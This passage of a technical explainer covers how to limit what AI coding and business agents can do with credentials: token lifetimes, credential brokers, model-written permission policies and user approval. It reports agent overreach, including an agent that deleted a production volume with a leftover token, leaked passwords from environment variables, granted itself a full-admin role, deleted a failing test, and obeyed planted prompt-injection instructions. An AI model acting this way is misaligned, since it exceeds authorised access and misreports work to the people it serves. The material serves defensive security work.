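The agent can still push a bad repair, such as one that deletes the failing test. The token's limits also don't apply to requests the agent makes with any other credential on the laptop.

### How much does a short lifetime help?

One common measure of exposure multiplies the number of credentials by the hours for which each is valid. Five tokens that each last 90 days give

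5 × 90 × 24 = 10,800 credential-hours,

while one token that lasts an hour gives 1. GitGuardian's *Short-Lived Credentials in Agentic Systems*, from a company that sells tools for finding leaked secrets, makes a similar comparison between a single 90-day key and a 15-minute token, and gets an 8,640-fold reduction.

Even short-lived tokens can add up to many hours of unnecessary access when many agents use them. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, imagines 100 agents that finish tasks in two minutes but hold 15-minute tokens. Each token stays valid for 13 minutes longer than necessary, and at 1,000 cycles per agent per day, the alliance counts 21,666 hours of needless exposure. An agent running one task at a time could complete only 720 two-minute tasks a day, but the total would still be 15,600 hours.

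Credential-hours measure how long a stolen or forgotten token stays useful, but they are a poor measure of what an agent can do with a token that still works. Railway deleted the PocketOS volume in about nine seconds, so a token that lasts an hour leaves time for many such deletions. A short lifetime might still have helped PocketOS, because the agent's token was left over from managing domains and would have been useless if it had expired soon after its last legitimate use. Expiry therefore protects well against misuse of leftover credentials but very little against misuse of the one issued for the current task.

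The measure also treats an hour with a cloud administrator key as equal to an hour with the pull-request token. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CreepScope*, count unnecessary permissions instead. If *A*ₜ is the set of permissions an agent can use at step *t* and *P*ₜ is the set it needs at that step, the exposure over a task is

Σₜ |*A*ₜ \ *P*ₜ|.

An agent might need to read a file, change a setting and then send a message, with a separate permission for each step. If it receives all three permissions at the start, at each step it holds two it doesn't need, for a total of 2 + 2 + 2 = 6. If it receives each permission when it first needs it and then keeps it, the total is 0 + 1 + 2 = 3. If it receives each permission when needed and loses it after that step, the total is 0.

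Across 12 scripted workflows, Yu and colleagues found average totals of 26, 13 and 0 for these three methods, and about 117 for an agent with unrestricted access. Granting permissions "just in time", when the agent first needed them, halved the total by eliminating exposure from permissions it had not yet used. Exposure from permissions it had finished with stayed at 13, and removing that requires revoking permissions after use.

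The figure of zero is a best case, because the researchers told the system exactly what each step required. They also ran a small test with a real model, Qwen2 7B, which had to send an email and then read a delivery receipt containing a planted request to send another. The model sent the second email in all nine runs where it still had permission and in none of the three where permission had lapsed. It finished the original task every time. The test used only one workflow, and it examined the response to a planted request, not overreach.

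### Services that offer only broad tokens

A company can't issue a token with narrower permissions than the service recognises. Auth0's *Why AI Agents Need Their Own Permission Model* (2026), from a company that sells login and authorization software, describes a support agent that should give small goodwill refunds. The billing service offers only one relevant scope, `billing:write`, which lets the agent refund any amount, change any customer's payment method and cancel any subscription. If a customer asks for a $10,000 refund, the token lets the agent issue it.

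Auth0's remedy is to check the amount before issuing a token. With a limit of $50 for the agent, a request for a $75 refund fails the test

*refund amount* ≤ *agent limit*,

and the harness asks a person to approve that exact refund. This works only if the agent never holds the `billing:write` token itself, because the billing service would still accept the token for a refund of any size.

Rich authorization requests would let the billing service enforce the limit, but the service has to define a suitable type first. A client also has no standard way to find out which fields a type contains. *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026) proposes one, but it is a draft and not yet a standard. It is also hard to decide whether a new request is narrower than one the user has already approved, because permission to write includes permission to read at some services and not at others.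 Lodderstedt and colleagues therefore leave the comparison to each authorization server.

### Permissions that are harmful together

An agent may need to read a confidential file and send email. Neither permission is alarming alone, but together they let the agent email the file to a stranger. Using a separate token for each service doesn't prevent this, because what the agent reads in one service stays in its context when it uses the next. Microsoft warns that an agent with access to email, files, support tickets and code can look low-risk at each service, even though its combined permissions allow actions that nobody approved as a whole. It recommends that companies analyse an agent's permissions in aggregate. Surapani and colleagues count limits on such combinations among the main unsolved problems in agent authorization.

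Silverlock's partial solution is to remove permissions as a task proceeds. In his example, a finance agent compares a payment processor's report with two ledgers and posts a summary to a messaging channel. Because the report is confidential, the harness cuts off the agent's access to the processor and to outside support staff before showing it the report. The agent can still read the ledgers and post a summary in a fixed format. The lost permissions don't return during that task, even if a person would approve them.

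This also prevents the agent from asking the processor a harmless question about the report. Silverlock accepts that broad rules will block some legitimate work, particularly while a company still classifies its data crudely. They would probably block more of a coding agent's work than the finance agent's, since a coding agent may need to read an internal log, search the web for the error and return to the log.

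### Tasks that outlast their tokens

If the repair takes 70 minutes, the pull-request token expires before the agent can push. An agent whose token has expired can go looking for someone else's, so a short lifetime could encourage the behaviour it is meant to contain. The harness should renew the token without involving the model.

Renewing a credential must extend its duration without adding permissions. Silverlock's design rechecks the original grant at each renewal and sets a maximum lifetime for the task. The Cloud Security Alliance also recommends limiting the number of renewals and logging each one.

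The refresh token, which OAuth clients usually use to renew access, can undo an access token's narrower scope. Campbell and colleagues explain that when a client requests a token for only part of what the user approved, the accompanying refresh token still covers everything the user approved. An agent that can read the refresh token could use it to get the remaining access, unless the authorization server also requires a secret or key that the agent doesn't have.

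Long tasks are also harder to stop. An agent may have exchanged its token for others or started a job that no longer checks the token. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) argues that cancelling the first token may therefore stop only part of the work. For example, if the coding agent has already asked an automated system to deploy its branch, the deployment may continue after the company cancels the agent's token. To stop the work completely, the company has to track the other tokens and jobs created with each token and cancel those too.

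### When the agent can use the signing key

Proof of possession prevents anyone who lacks the private key from using a token. It doesn't stop an agent that can read the key, and an agent running on a laptop usually can if the harness keeps the key in an ordinary file.

Special hardware can store a key so that no program can copy it. But Fett and colleagues note that hostile code running inside the client can still use the key to sign new proofs while the client is online. An agent can do the same if its commands can request signatures from the hardware. The Cloud Security Alliance describes a key that the agent holds, which would stop a thief but not an overreaching agent. Silverlock gives the key to the harness and keeps it from the model.

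Even then, the proof covers each request's type and address but not its body, which is where a request to open a pull request would normally name the branches. If the agent altered the body after the harness checked it, the signature would still be valid. Silverlock therefore requires the harness to finalize the complete request, check it and send exactly that version.

### Acting as the user or under its own name

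Jones and colleagues distinguish two ways for one party to use another's rights, impersonation and delegation. With impersonation, the service can't tell the agent from the user. With delegation, the agent keeps its own identity and the token shows that it acts for the user. The agent can also use its own account without mentioning the user.

| Arrangement | Access | What the service's log shows |
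|---|---|---|
| The agent uses the developer's credential | Everything the credential allows | Only the developer |
| The agent uses only its own account | The same for every user, and possibly more than a given user has | Only the agent |
| The agent uses a token that names both | The overlap of their rights, if the authorization server applies the intersection rule | Both |

Naming both the agent and its user in the credential is best for access and accountability, but the service has to support it. Surapani and colleagues find that the large cloud providers' access systems can identify an agent but don't show the service what its human user delegated. McGuinness (2026) says in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* that existing standards don't record delegation consistently across token types. His draft separates the registered application, the person who authorised the work and the program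 doing it.

The record can also include a chain of agents. If the coding agent passes work to a helper that runs the tests, the helper's token can name the helper as the current actor and the coding agent as an earlier one. Under RFC 8693, services must not use the earlier names when deciding whether to allow a request. The chain helps an investigator afterwards, but it doesn't reduce the helper's access, so the token still has to be narrowed when the coding agent passes the work on.

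Recommendations differ somewhat on how long an agent's identity should last. Microsoft recommends a stable identity with a named human owner, and temporary permissions for each piece of work. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) suggests creating an agent instance for one task, with only the credentials it needs, and removing it afterwards. A company can combine the two approaches by giving every instance its own identifier and linking it to a permanent, named agent. The company can then suspend the agent as a whole and still tell its instances apart.

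Giving an agent its own identity can weaken a company's other controls. GitHub doesn't let the author of a pull request approve it. If the agent opens the request under its own name, the developer who asked for the change is no longer the author and could approve it alone. A company that wants a second person to check every change needs an extra rule for agents.

The names in a log also don't show whether the user approved a particular action, since an agent that overreaches with a delegated token still acts under the user's name. Microsoft therefore advises companies to record the permissions in force, the resource and the action along with both identities. If a token is as narrow as the one for the pull request, the service will refuse many attempts at overreach. Those refusals should be logged too, because they may be the first sign that an agent is looking for another way to get access.

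## How can an agent use a secret it cannot read?

Narrow tokens don't help with other credentials the agent can read, or with services that offer only broad ones. Engineers can deal with both problems by keeping secrets in a credential broker, a trusted service that makes authenticated requests for the agent or issues it short-lived credentials. A broker can stop an agent from copying a secret, but it can only stop the agent from misusing that secret if it checks each request closely enough.

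### How secrets reach an agent

An agent can read a secret without looking for one. *'I leaked secrets': An AI agent confessed to its own data leak* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that couldn't find its configuration file during a routine code review. The assistant read all of the computer's environment variables instead and exposed live passwords.

Configuration files are another common route. Many setup guides for MCP servers, which connect a model to outside services, tell users to put API keys directly in them. Secrets can also end up in shell history, the file where a terminal records past commands. Docker's *Manage credentials*, part of its agent sandbox documentation, warns that this happens when a user types a secret into a command, and that other programs running under the same account can see the secret.

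Debugging output has become riskier because harnesses pass it to the model. Code that prints a token to the terminal used to show it only to the person at that terminal, but when an agent runs the code, the token enters the model's context, the text the model works from. In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined 17,022 skills (add-on packages that teach an agent a task) from one large marketplace and found that debug logging accounted for 73.5% of the flaws that leaked credentials.

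An agent can later expose a secret that is in its context. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) includes test tasks in which an agent reads credentials during one job, and the user then asks for a new file with a database's host and address. The agent also copies the live credentials into the new file. Some harnesses log every tool call in full, so an agent that reads the log to investigate a fault can print secrets from earlier work.

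Telling a model to keep a secret doesn't reliably protect it. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) tested eight commercial models with short secrets in their context. The researchers could reconstruct four-digit secrets exactly in 82% of cases from the models' answers to ordinary requests. An API key is much longer, so it would probably be harder to recover this way. But a program they trained to write prompts that draw out secrets extracted full nine-digit US Social Security numbers from a realistic agent.

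### How many secrets are lying around

*The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), published by the vendor GitGuardian, contains the most widely quoted figures. The company counted 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub commits (saved changes to code) in 2025, 34% more than the year before. Public commits grew by 43% over the same period, so the rise came from more commits rather than more secrets per commit.

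Private code matters more than public code for most workplace agents, and it contains secrets more often. GitGuardian found at least one secret in 32.2% of internal repositories, compared with 5.6% of public ones. It also found 24,008 different secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub, 2,117 of which worked at the time.

Agents also leak credentials. In 2025, 3.2% of public commits that developers wrote with Claude Code exposed a credential, compared with 1.5% of all public commits. By December, the number of secrets per commit written with Claude Code had fallen to about the level for human-only commits.

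GitGuardian analysed data that the Shai-Hulud 2 malware had stolen from 6,943 computers. It found 33,185 different secrets, at least 3,760 of which still worked. Each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine, such as settings files and tool caches. However, 59% of the machines were automated build servers, so the figures don't describe a typical laptop.

Many secrets keep working long after they leak. GitGuardian retested credentials it had confirmed as valid in 2022, and more than 64% still worked in January 2026. In a later post about the Hugging Face intrusion, GitGuardian wrote that 60.4% of identities held long-lived secrets, but in the original report, that figure is the share of flagged policy violations that involved such secrets.

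### One request through a broker

fnox's *Credential proxy*, the documentation for an open-source secrets tool, describes a simple broker in enough detail to follow one request. Suppose the developer with the failing test writes a rule that lets the agent use a GitHub token only for certain types of request to the project's repository.

1. fnox fetches the token from the developer's password manager and starts a proxy, a program that relays network requests.
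2. It starts the agent with a meaningless placeholder in the environment variable where the token would normally be.
3. The agent asks GitHub to open the pull request and sends the placeholder as its credential.
4. The proxy compares the request's destination, type and path with the developer's rule, and verifies that the server really is GitHub.
5. If everything matches, the proxy replaces the placeholder with the token and forwards the request.
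6. If GitHub's reply happens to contain the token, the proxy puts the placeholder back before the agent sees it.
7. The proxy logs the request and the name of the secret it used, but not the secret itself.

By default, fnox refuses any request to a destination without a rule. The placeholder is useless outside this session, so if the agent saves it in a script or posts it to a message board, nobody can use it to log in to GitHub.

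Brokers differ in where they allow the swap. fnox replaces the placeholder in one specified part of the request and refuses the request if the placeholder appears anywhere else. An experimental Docker option replaces it wherever it appears. With that option, an agent that pasted its settings into a bug report on the same service could publish the real secret.

A broker also has to be isolated from the agent. fnox warns that, without a sandbox, an agent running under the developer's account can read fnox's configuration or request the secret through fnox. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* recommends running the proxy outside the agent's environment. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a healthcare deployment that runs the proxy in a separate container next to each agent, after an audit found credentials in shell start-up files, project folders and configuration files that any user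 could read. Network limits also have to force the agent's traffic through the broker.

### What hiding a secret doesn't prevent

If a broker had held PocketOS's Railway token, the agent could not have found it in an unrelated file. But if the company had let the agent manage domains through a broker that added the token to every request to Railway, the broker would have forwarded the deletion request too, and Railway would still have deleted the volume.

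Checking the address might not have prevented the deletion, because Railway's API uses GraphQL and receives requests to change a domain and to delete a volume at the same address. Only the request body names the operation. fnox doesn't check the body, and according to its documentation, the command can still do whatever the rules allow. To prevent the deletion, the broker would have had to read the body and refuse any operation other than a domain change.

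*SUDP* (2026), a proposed protocol for letting agents use secrets, defines this problem more precisely as one of "reusable authority". An agent has reusable authority if it can use the secret, or anything derived from it that the service accepts, to cause more than one operation at that service. A token that lasts 60 seconds qualifies, because the agent can send many requests in that time. A placeholder doesn't strictly qualify, because the service would reject it. But if the broker accepts the placeholder for every matching request, the agent has much the same power for as long as the session lasts. This is a version of the confused deputy problem, with the broker as the deputy.

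GitHub hides secrets from its agents and also delays their changes. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes agents that run in a container with no secrets but could still flood a repository with pointless pull requests. While an agent is running, it can read from GitHub but can only queue changes. When it finishes, ordinary software discards any type of change that the workflow's author didn't allow, limits the number of changes (to three pull requests, for example) and removes unwanted links and secrets. This works if changes can wait until the end of a run, but an agent that has to see the result of one change before making the next would need a different arrangement.

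### CapSeal

*CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) presents a broker that checks the content of a request as well as its destination. An agent first opens a session and asks for permission for a specific action, such as sending one type of request to one address. If the policy allows it, the broker returns a handle that works only in that session and has an expiry time and a maximum number of uses. Each time the agent uses the handle, it must include a new sequence number, a unique code and the time, so that nobody can replay an old request.

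For web requests, the broker checks the type, host, path, size and headers, and then compares the body with a schema that describes the fields it may contain. It adds the secret only after these checks. For remote commands over SSH, the broker runs the command itself. It checks the server's identity, accepts only commands that match an approved template, and limits how much output it returns.

CapSeal writes its schemas in JSON Type Definition, a format that can require a refund amount to be a number but cannot set a maximum such as $50. The broker has to enforce that limit through its separate policy rules.

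Jin and colleagues compared CapSeal with two systems that gave the agent its secrets directly. The prompts in their scripted tests asked for a normal action, the secret itself or an action outside the permitted scope.

| Test | Two systems with direct access to secrets | CapSeal |
|---|---|---|
| API key leaked in a web task | 100% | 0% |
| SSH secret leaked | 0% | 0% |
| Unauthorised use of a credential, web or SSH | 0% | 0% |
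| Normal task completed | 100% | 100% |

The systems differ only on the first test, and that result follows largely from the design, because an agent can't print a key it never receives. No unauthorised request succeeded in any of the systems, so the tests don't show whether CapSeal's checks reduce misuse, which matters more for overreach. The results are also imprecise, since the 95% confidence interval Jin and colleagues give for unauthorised use runs up to 3.7%, which is what 100 trials with no failures would produce.

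In tests, CapSeal added 0.149 milliseconds to a typical web request and 0.208 milliseconds to an SSH command, far less time than a model takes to write a sentence. The tests used servers on the same machine and excluded SSH connection setup time. A company that runs its broker elsewhere on the network would see a longer delay.

CapSeal assumes that the operating system keeps programs apart and correctly identifies the calling program to the broker. It also assumes that nobody hostile has administrator rights on the machine, since an administrator could read the broker's memory or replace its software. This second assumption isn't always safe with agents. The early version of Opus 4.6 gained administrator access to a third party's machine, and an agent that did the same on the broker's machine could read every secret there.

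### Vaults, signing services and workload identity

A broker that forwards every request is only one way to keep long-lived secrets from an agent.

| Method | What the agent holds | What an overreaching agent can do | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broker that forwards requests | A placeholder or handle | Make any request the broker's rules allow | The broker has to understand each service's requests |
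| Vault that issues short-lived secrets | A working credential | Use or copy the credential until it expires | The service has to support short-lived credentials |
| Signing service | A connection through which it can request signatures | Use the key wherever the signing service permits | The signing service may not know what a signature is for |
| Workload identity | Proof of which program it is | Get whatever access that program may have | The identity doesn't show which task the program is doing |

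In *Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)*, a proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force and not a standard, Hartman (2026) prefers short-lived credentials where the service can issue them. The agent then contacts the service directly, so the broker doesn't slow down every request. Forwarding requests through the broker isolates the secret better and works with almost any service, but if the broker fails, the agent's work stops. For old services that accept only long-lived keys, the proposal's last resort is to give the agent the real key and cancel it afterwards. If the cancellation fails, the agent still has a working key.

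Short-lived credentials still need a careful policy for issuing them. Hartman, in *Your AI Agent Is an Easily Confused Deputy*, imagines an attacker taking over an agent that holds a 60-second token for reading server statistics. He argues that the attacker can't move on to the company's database because the agent has no credential for it yet. But the agent can request one, and the broker will issue it if the policy automatically approves that agent's database queries.

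A signing service signs requests with a key but never releases it. On a developer's laptop, a program called SSH agent can hold a private key and sign login requests with it. Docker lets a sandboxed AI agent request these signatures without being able to copy the key. Jin and colleagues rejected this approach for CapSeal because the connection itself gives powerful access that is hard to limit. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes a more restrictive version in which hardware holds a separate key for each service, trusted software, rather than the agent, chooses the service, and a person can approve individual actions.

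Workload identity replaces a stored secret with proof of which program is running and where. The computing platform checks the program and gives it a short-lived certificate or token. SPIFFE is a common standard for this. *AI Identity* (2026) explains that HashiCorp's Vault, a widely used secrets vault, now accepts a SPIFFE certificate in exchange for a vault token, so an agent no longer needs a stored password to open it. GitHub offers a similar option for agents that use Google's Gemini models, so the repository doesn't need to store a long-lived API key. The agent then has no stored key to find, but any command it runs in the same environment may be able to use the same identity.

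### The broker as a target

A broker gathers secrets that used to be scattered across many machines, so one successful attack can expose all of them. In March 2026, attackers put credential-stealing code into releases of LiteLLM, software that companies use to hold keys for many AI providers and route requests to them. Hartman cites estimates of more than 300 gigabytes of stolen credentials, affecting about 500,000 corporate identities. Anthropic lists LiteLLM among the tools that can add credentials to an agent's requests.

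LiteLLM's concentration of keys, which Hartman blames for the damage, was only part of the cause. Scattered secrets also increased the losses, because by his own account the malicious code collected SSH keys, `.env` files and database passwords from any machine that ran it.

GitGuardian's researchers found a similar weakness in Smithery, a service that hosts MCP servers. A flaw exposed a token whose excessive permissions gave access to more than 3,000 hosted servers and to API keys belonging to thousands of customers. The researchers reported the flaw to Smithery.

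Hartman's proposal reduces the danger by splitting the broker into two parts. One part decides whether to approve a request and never handles credentials. The other handles credentials but acts only on signed approvals. An attacker who takes over the first part gets no secrets from it directly. The second part must still load a real credential into memory when it creates a short-lived one, and Hartman accepts that his preferred method can't avoid this risk.

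### Clearing the machine first

A broker doesn't protect secrets the agent can already read, so someone has to remove them before the agent starts. Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup* uses a small program to launch the agent without inherited environment variables that look like credentials, such as those for Amazon's cloud and GitHub. The program doesn't affect files, so the agent can still read a password in the project folder.

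Anthropic lists common files to leave out, including `.env` files, stored Git passwords, cloud credentials and private keys. fnox hides many of the same locations in its sandbox, but a credential anywhere else remains readable unless the user adds it to the list.

Anthropic also suggests copying only the source files the agent needs, which is safer because it follows the principle of fail-safe defaults. The copied files could still contain secrets, as nearly a third of internal repositories do, so the developer should scan them first. If the copy includes the repository's history, the scan must also cover earlier versions, since deleting a password from the current file doesn't remove it from those.

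### Rotation and revocation

Revoking a secret makes every copy of it useless at once, which matters when a typical machine holds eight copies. Rotating a secret means issuing a replacement and then disabling the old one. GitGuardian says companies put this off, and many do nothing, because the same credential may be in build systems, software packages and several teams' settings, and disabling it could break any of them.

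A broker makes rotation easier because the agents hold only placeholders, so the company can replace the secret in one place. The company still has to check how long the broker keeps old values. By default, Docker's proxy keeps a secret for 55 minutes after fetching it from a password manager, so it could go on using the old one until that time runs out.

When an agent misuses its access, a forwarding broker can stop accepting its requests immediately. Stopping an agent that holds a short-lived token is slower, because the service may have stored an earlier decision to accept the token. Hartman concludes that some delay is unavoidable and relies mainly on very short token lifetimes. In *Delegation Without Trust* (2026), a broker that cancels one token also cancels every token derived from it, including any held by helpers. Sweeney's draft standard, *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (2026),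 proposes the same kind of cancellation.

If an agent has already read a real secret, the company has to revoke the secret as well as cut off the agent, because the secret may by then be in the conversation, a log or a file the agent wrote. After the July 2026 intrusion, Hugging Face rebuilt the affected servers and replaced the credentials it knew were exposed. According to GitGuardian, it also began replacing others as a precaution.

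All of this depends on somebody noticing the misuse. Hartman recommends planting decoy credentials that no legitimate task would ever use. If an agent tries one, the broker revokes all the agent's other credentials and alerts the security team. Decoys are well suited to catching overreach, because an agent that searches a disk for tokens may try whatever it finds. But if it finds a working token first, it may never try the decoy.

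## Who decides what access a task needs?

Somebody has to write the rules that narrow tokens and credential brokers enforce. A request in ordinary language seldom lists the access the task needs, and sometimes the full list becomes clear only after the agent has started work.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to do whatever Alice asks in an email with the subject "TODOs for the week". At first, the agent only needs permission to find that email. Alice's email asks for a summary of the user's recent emails, posted to the user's Slack account, so the agent now also needs permission to read other emails, look up the account and post a message. Nobody could have worked that out from the original request. If one of the other emails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, that instruction reaches the agent by email,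 just as Alice's list did.

Whether an action is appropriate can also depend on the task. In *SkillScope*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined add-on skills for agents. One skill records a user's work sessions and draws a chart, but also tells the agent to send the report to an outside Telegram account and collect the computer's network settings. A user who only asks to see last week's chart has authorised neither. Wu and colleagues count an action as over-privileged if the request doesn't cover it or if the task succeeds without it. They found such actions in 6,590 of 68,312 skills. When they rewrote skills to run these actions only if the task called for them, over-privileged actions fell by 88.56% and every test task still succeeded.

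### Roles, rules and classifiers

| Method | Who or what decides | Information used | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed role | An administrator, when setting up the agent | The agent's job | Every task gets the same access |
| Written rules | A user or administrator, before the task | Expected commands, folders and services | People write broad rules or postpone the decision |
| Model-written rules | A language model, before and sometimes during the task | The request and, in some designs, what the agent has read since | Misleading text can affect the rules |
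| Task classifier | A model trained to predict permissions, before the task | The request | It can't foresee needs that appear later |

Written rules can be precise, but many users make them very broad. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule letting some shell commands run without a prompt. It also reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow an interpreter such as Python, which can run almost anything.

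Some people put off deciding what an agent may do. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 35 people from outside the software industry to set four standing rules for an agent. The rules covered spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information, and each could be set to "allow", "ask" or "never". Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions while the agent was working.

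### Rules that a model writes

Progent has a language model write the rules for each task, but ordinary software enforces them. A rule names a tool and the arguments it may receive, and Progent blocks any call that matches no rule. In the example of Alice's email, it works like this:

1. The first policy allows only a search for emails from Alice with that subject.
2. After the agent reads the list, the model proposes adding permission to read recent emails, look up the Slack account and send Slack messages. This expands the agent's access, so it needs approval.
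3. Once the agent has found the user's Slack name, the model proposes limiting messages to that account. This only narrows access, so Progent applies it automatically.
4. If the planted instruction misleads the model into proposing permission to send email, the change is another expansion, and the approver can refuse it.

If *A*(*P*) is the set of tool calls that policy *P* allows, a new policy *P*′ takes effect without approval only if

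*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*).

A solver, a program that checks logical conditions, makes this comparison, so the result doesn't depend on the model's judgement. In tests on AgentDojo, only 6% of updates were expansions, which suggests that a person would not have to approve many.

Progent reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, even when every policy expansion was approved automatically. Under that setting, though, the solver no longer blocks anything, and the protection depends on the model not proposing bad rules. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attacks succeeded. These tests used planted instructions, so they don't show how well Progent would contain an agent that overreaches on its own.

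*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent for relying on careful prompting to protect the model that updates the rules, and recommends that a separate, isolated model check each update. Conseca, the system in Tsai and Bagdasarian's *Contextual Agent Security* (2025), is stricter. Its model also writes a policy for each task, in a form that a person can check, but receives only trusted information, such as what the user has provided, so an email from a stranger can't change the policy.

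The drawback is that the model has less information about the task. Tsai and Bagdasarian acknowledge that it would ideally have the full context. In the example above, it would have no indication that the task involves Slack unless somebody had classed Alice's email as trusted. UMass Amherst's *Bagdasarian's Contextual Agent Security Adopted in Google Cloud Gemini Enterprise* reports that Google now uses the design in its platform for company agents.

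### Noyan's three layers

Noyan proposes settling an agent's permissions before it starts, without letting the agent take part in the decision. The design has three layers:

- A role ceiling sets the most access that an agent in a given department may have.
- A classifier reads the request and predicts which permissions it requires.
- A set of prohibitions removes dangerous combinations, such as reading a database and sending email outside the company.

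The agent receives a permission only if it is within the ceiling, the classifier predicts it and no prohibition removes it.

To test the design, Noyan created 600 tasks for a fictional software company with six departments. A language model wrote the requests without seeing the list of permissions. In a separate step, a model labelled each request with the smallest set of permissions it needed. The labels agreed closely with expert review of 60 tasks (Cohen's *κ* = 0.917, where 1 is perfect agreement).

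There are 15 permissions, such as reading GitHub or writing to Slack. Noyan gives the four riskiest a weight of 3, the next eight a weight of 2 and the other three a weight of 1. An agent with all of them therefore has a total exposure of

4 × 3 + 8 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 31.

The classifier is RoBERTa-large, a small language model that Noyan trained on 500 of the tasks and tested on the other 100. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, which Noyan published in September 2026, gives these results:

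| Layers in use | Average exposure removed, out of 31 | Share removed |
|---|---|---|
| Role ceiling | 8.65 | 27.9% |
| Classifier | 26.11 | 84.2% |
| Role ceiling and classifier | 26.15 | 84.4% |
| All three layers | 26.15 | 84.4% |

The gap between 27.9% and 84.4% is the main argument for setting access by task rather than by role. But the measure counts every permission removed, including those the task needed, so an agent with no access would score 100%. The ceiling's small contribution on top of the classifier was harmful because it came from two tasks in which the ceiling removed a permission the task required.

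An over-grant gives a task more access than it needs, and an under-grant gives it less. In one of Noyan's examples, an engineering agent has to summarise a page in Confluence, a company's internal knowledge base. The agent needs one permission, but its role ceiling contains 13.

| Permissions granted | Over-grant | Under-grant | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole role ceiling | 12 permissions | None | The agent can write the summary and do much else |
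| Read Confluence | None | None | The agent can do the task and no more |
| Read Confluence and the database | Read the database, with a weight of 3 | None | The agent can do the task but could also read company data |
| Read the database | Read the database, with a weight of 3 | Read Confluence | The agent can't do the task but could read company data |

In the main comparison, the fine-tuned classifier withheld at least one needed permission in 21% of tasks and granted an unnecessary one in 23%. Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose model given six examples in its prompt, withheld a needed permission in 11% of tasks and granted an unnecessary one in 42%. With the slightly stricter settings that produced the 84.4% figure, the ceiling and classifier together withheld a needed permission in 23% of tasks.

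Before the experiments, Noyan set two conditions for real use. Under-grants had to occur in fewer than 10% of tasks, and average precision, the share of granted permissions that the task needed, had to be at least 0.90. No setting met both conditions. The strictest setting of the fine-tuned classifier reached a precision of 0.941 but caused under-grants in 27% of tasks. The loosest Haiku setting reduced under-grants to 10% of tasks, but its precision was 0.697.

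Noyan would rather grant too little access than too much, because too little gives an attacker nothing to use. The choice is less clear for overreach, because a classifier that breaks a fifth of tasks would give agents many more reasons to look for credentials. Granting too little is probably safe only if the agent can't reach other credentials and can easily ask for more access.

The prohibitions had no effect in the full system because the classifier never granted a forbidden pair of permissions. Without the classifier, the prohibitions removed 11.5% to 13.6% of the weighted ceiling in three departments, but also blocked 6.0% to 31.1% of those departments' legitimate tasks. Almost all the blocked tasks needed only one permission from the pair. Noyan therefore recommends blocking the second permission only when an agent tries to use it after the first, but hasn't tested this.

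All these results come from synthetic data, and the classifier was trained and tested on the same six departments. The test set is small, so the difference between 21% and 11% is ten tasks. Every request was legitimate, and Noyan is built on the assumption that a task doesn't grow once it has begun, which rules out cases like Alice's email. A company could learn more from Noyan's observe-only mode, which leaves the agent's access unchanged and logs each time the agent uses a permission that Noyan would have refused.

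A better classifier might not help much. Permission to read the database accounted for 34% of the fine-tuned classifier's weighted over-grants. That permission covers both harmless and sensitive data, so Noyan argues that the next step is to split it.

### Asking for more access

An agent that finds its access too narrow needs a legitimate way to request more. Neither the agent nor anything it reads must be able to influence the decision. Iyer and Babu's system hides risky tools until a trusted source authorises them, for example when the user confirms. When they let planted text supply the authorisation, the protection collapsed. Progent lets users choose an approver for each tool, so extra access to trusted local data might be approved automatically while a request to send email goes to a person.

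An agent can usually edit the files in its project, so those files shouldn't be able to expand its access. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), Claude Code ignores a project's settings file if it would turn on auto mode. If the file would turn off permission checks, the session starts in manual mode.

Approval can last for one action, one task or indefinitely. Shorter approvals mean more prompts, which many users choose to avoid. Anthropic found that 62% of users had used the mode that bypasses permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Approval that expires when the task ends, as in the pull-request example, is a reasonable compromise.

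The approver also needs to see what the new access allows, not just why it was requested. In one case at Anthropic, a user asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and Claude chose a cloud role with full administrative control. An approval prompt that mentioned only billing would have hidden the problem, which would have been obvious from a list comparing the permissions the role would add with those the user requested.

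Plain language helps people who don't recognise tool names, but translating those names can introduce errors. Yan's system uses a language model to sort tools by consequence, such as deleting or spending. In a simulation of "never" rules, it failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have blocked and stopped 4% that it should have allowed. Yan concludes that the system isn't reliable enough to be a security boundary on its own.

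### Do people read what they approve?

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they evidently read some requests, though they may reject plans for reasons unrelated to security.

Anthropic tested people's attention more directly by paying 1,053 professional testers to work on a coding task. Partway through, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a real developer. Anthropic was also making the case for auto mode,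 which it was about to turn on by default. Even so, the low refusal rate suggests that manual approval is weak protection in long coding sessions.

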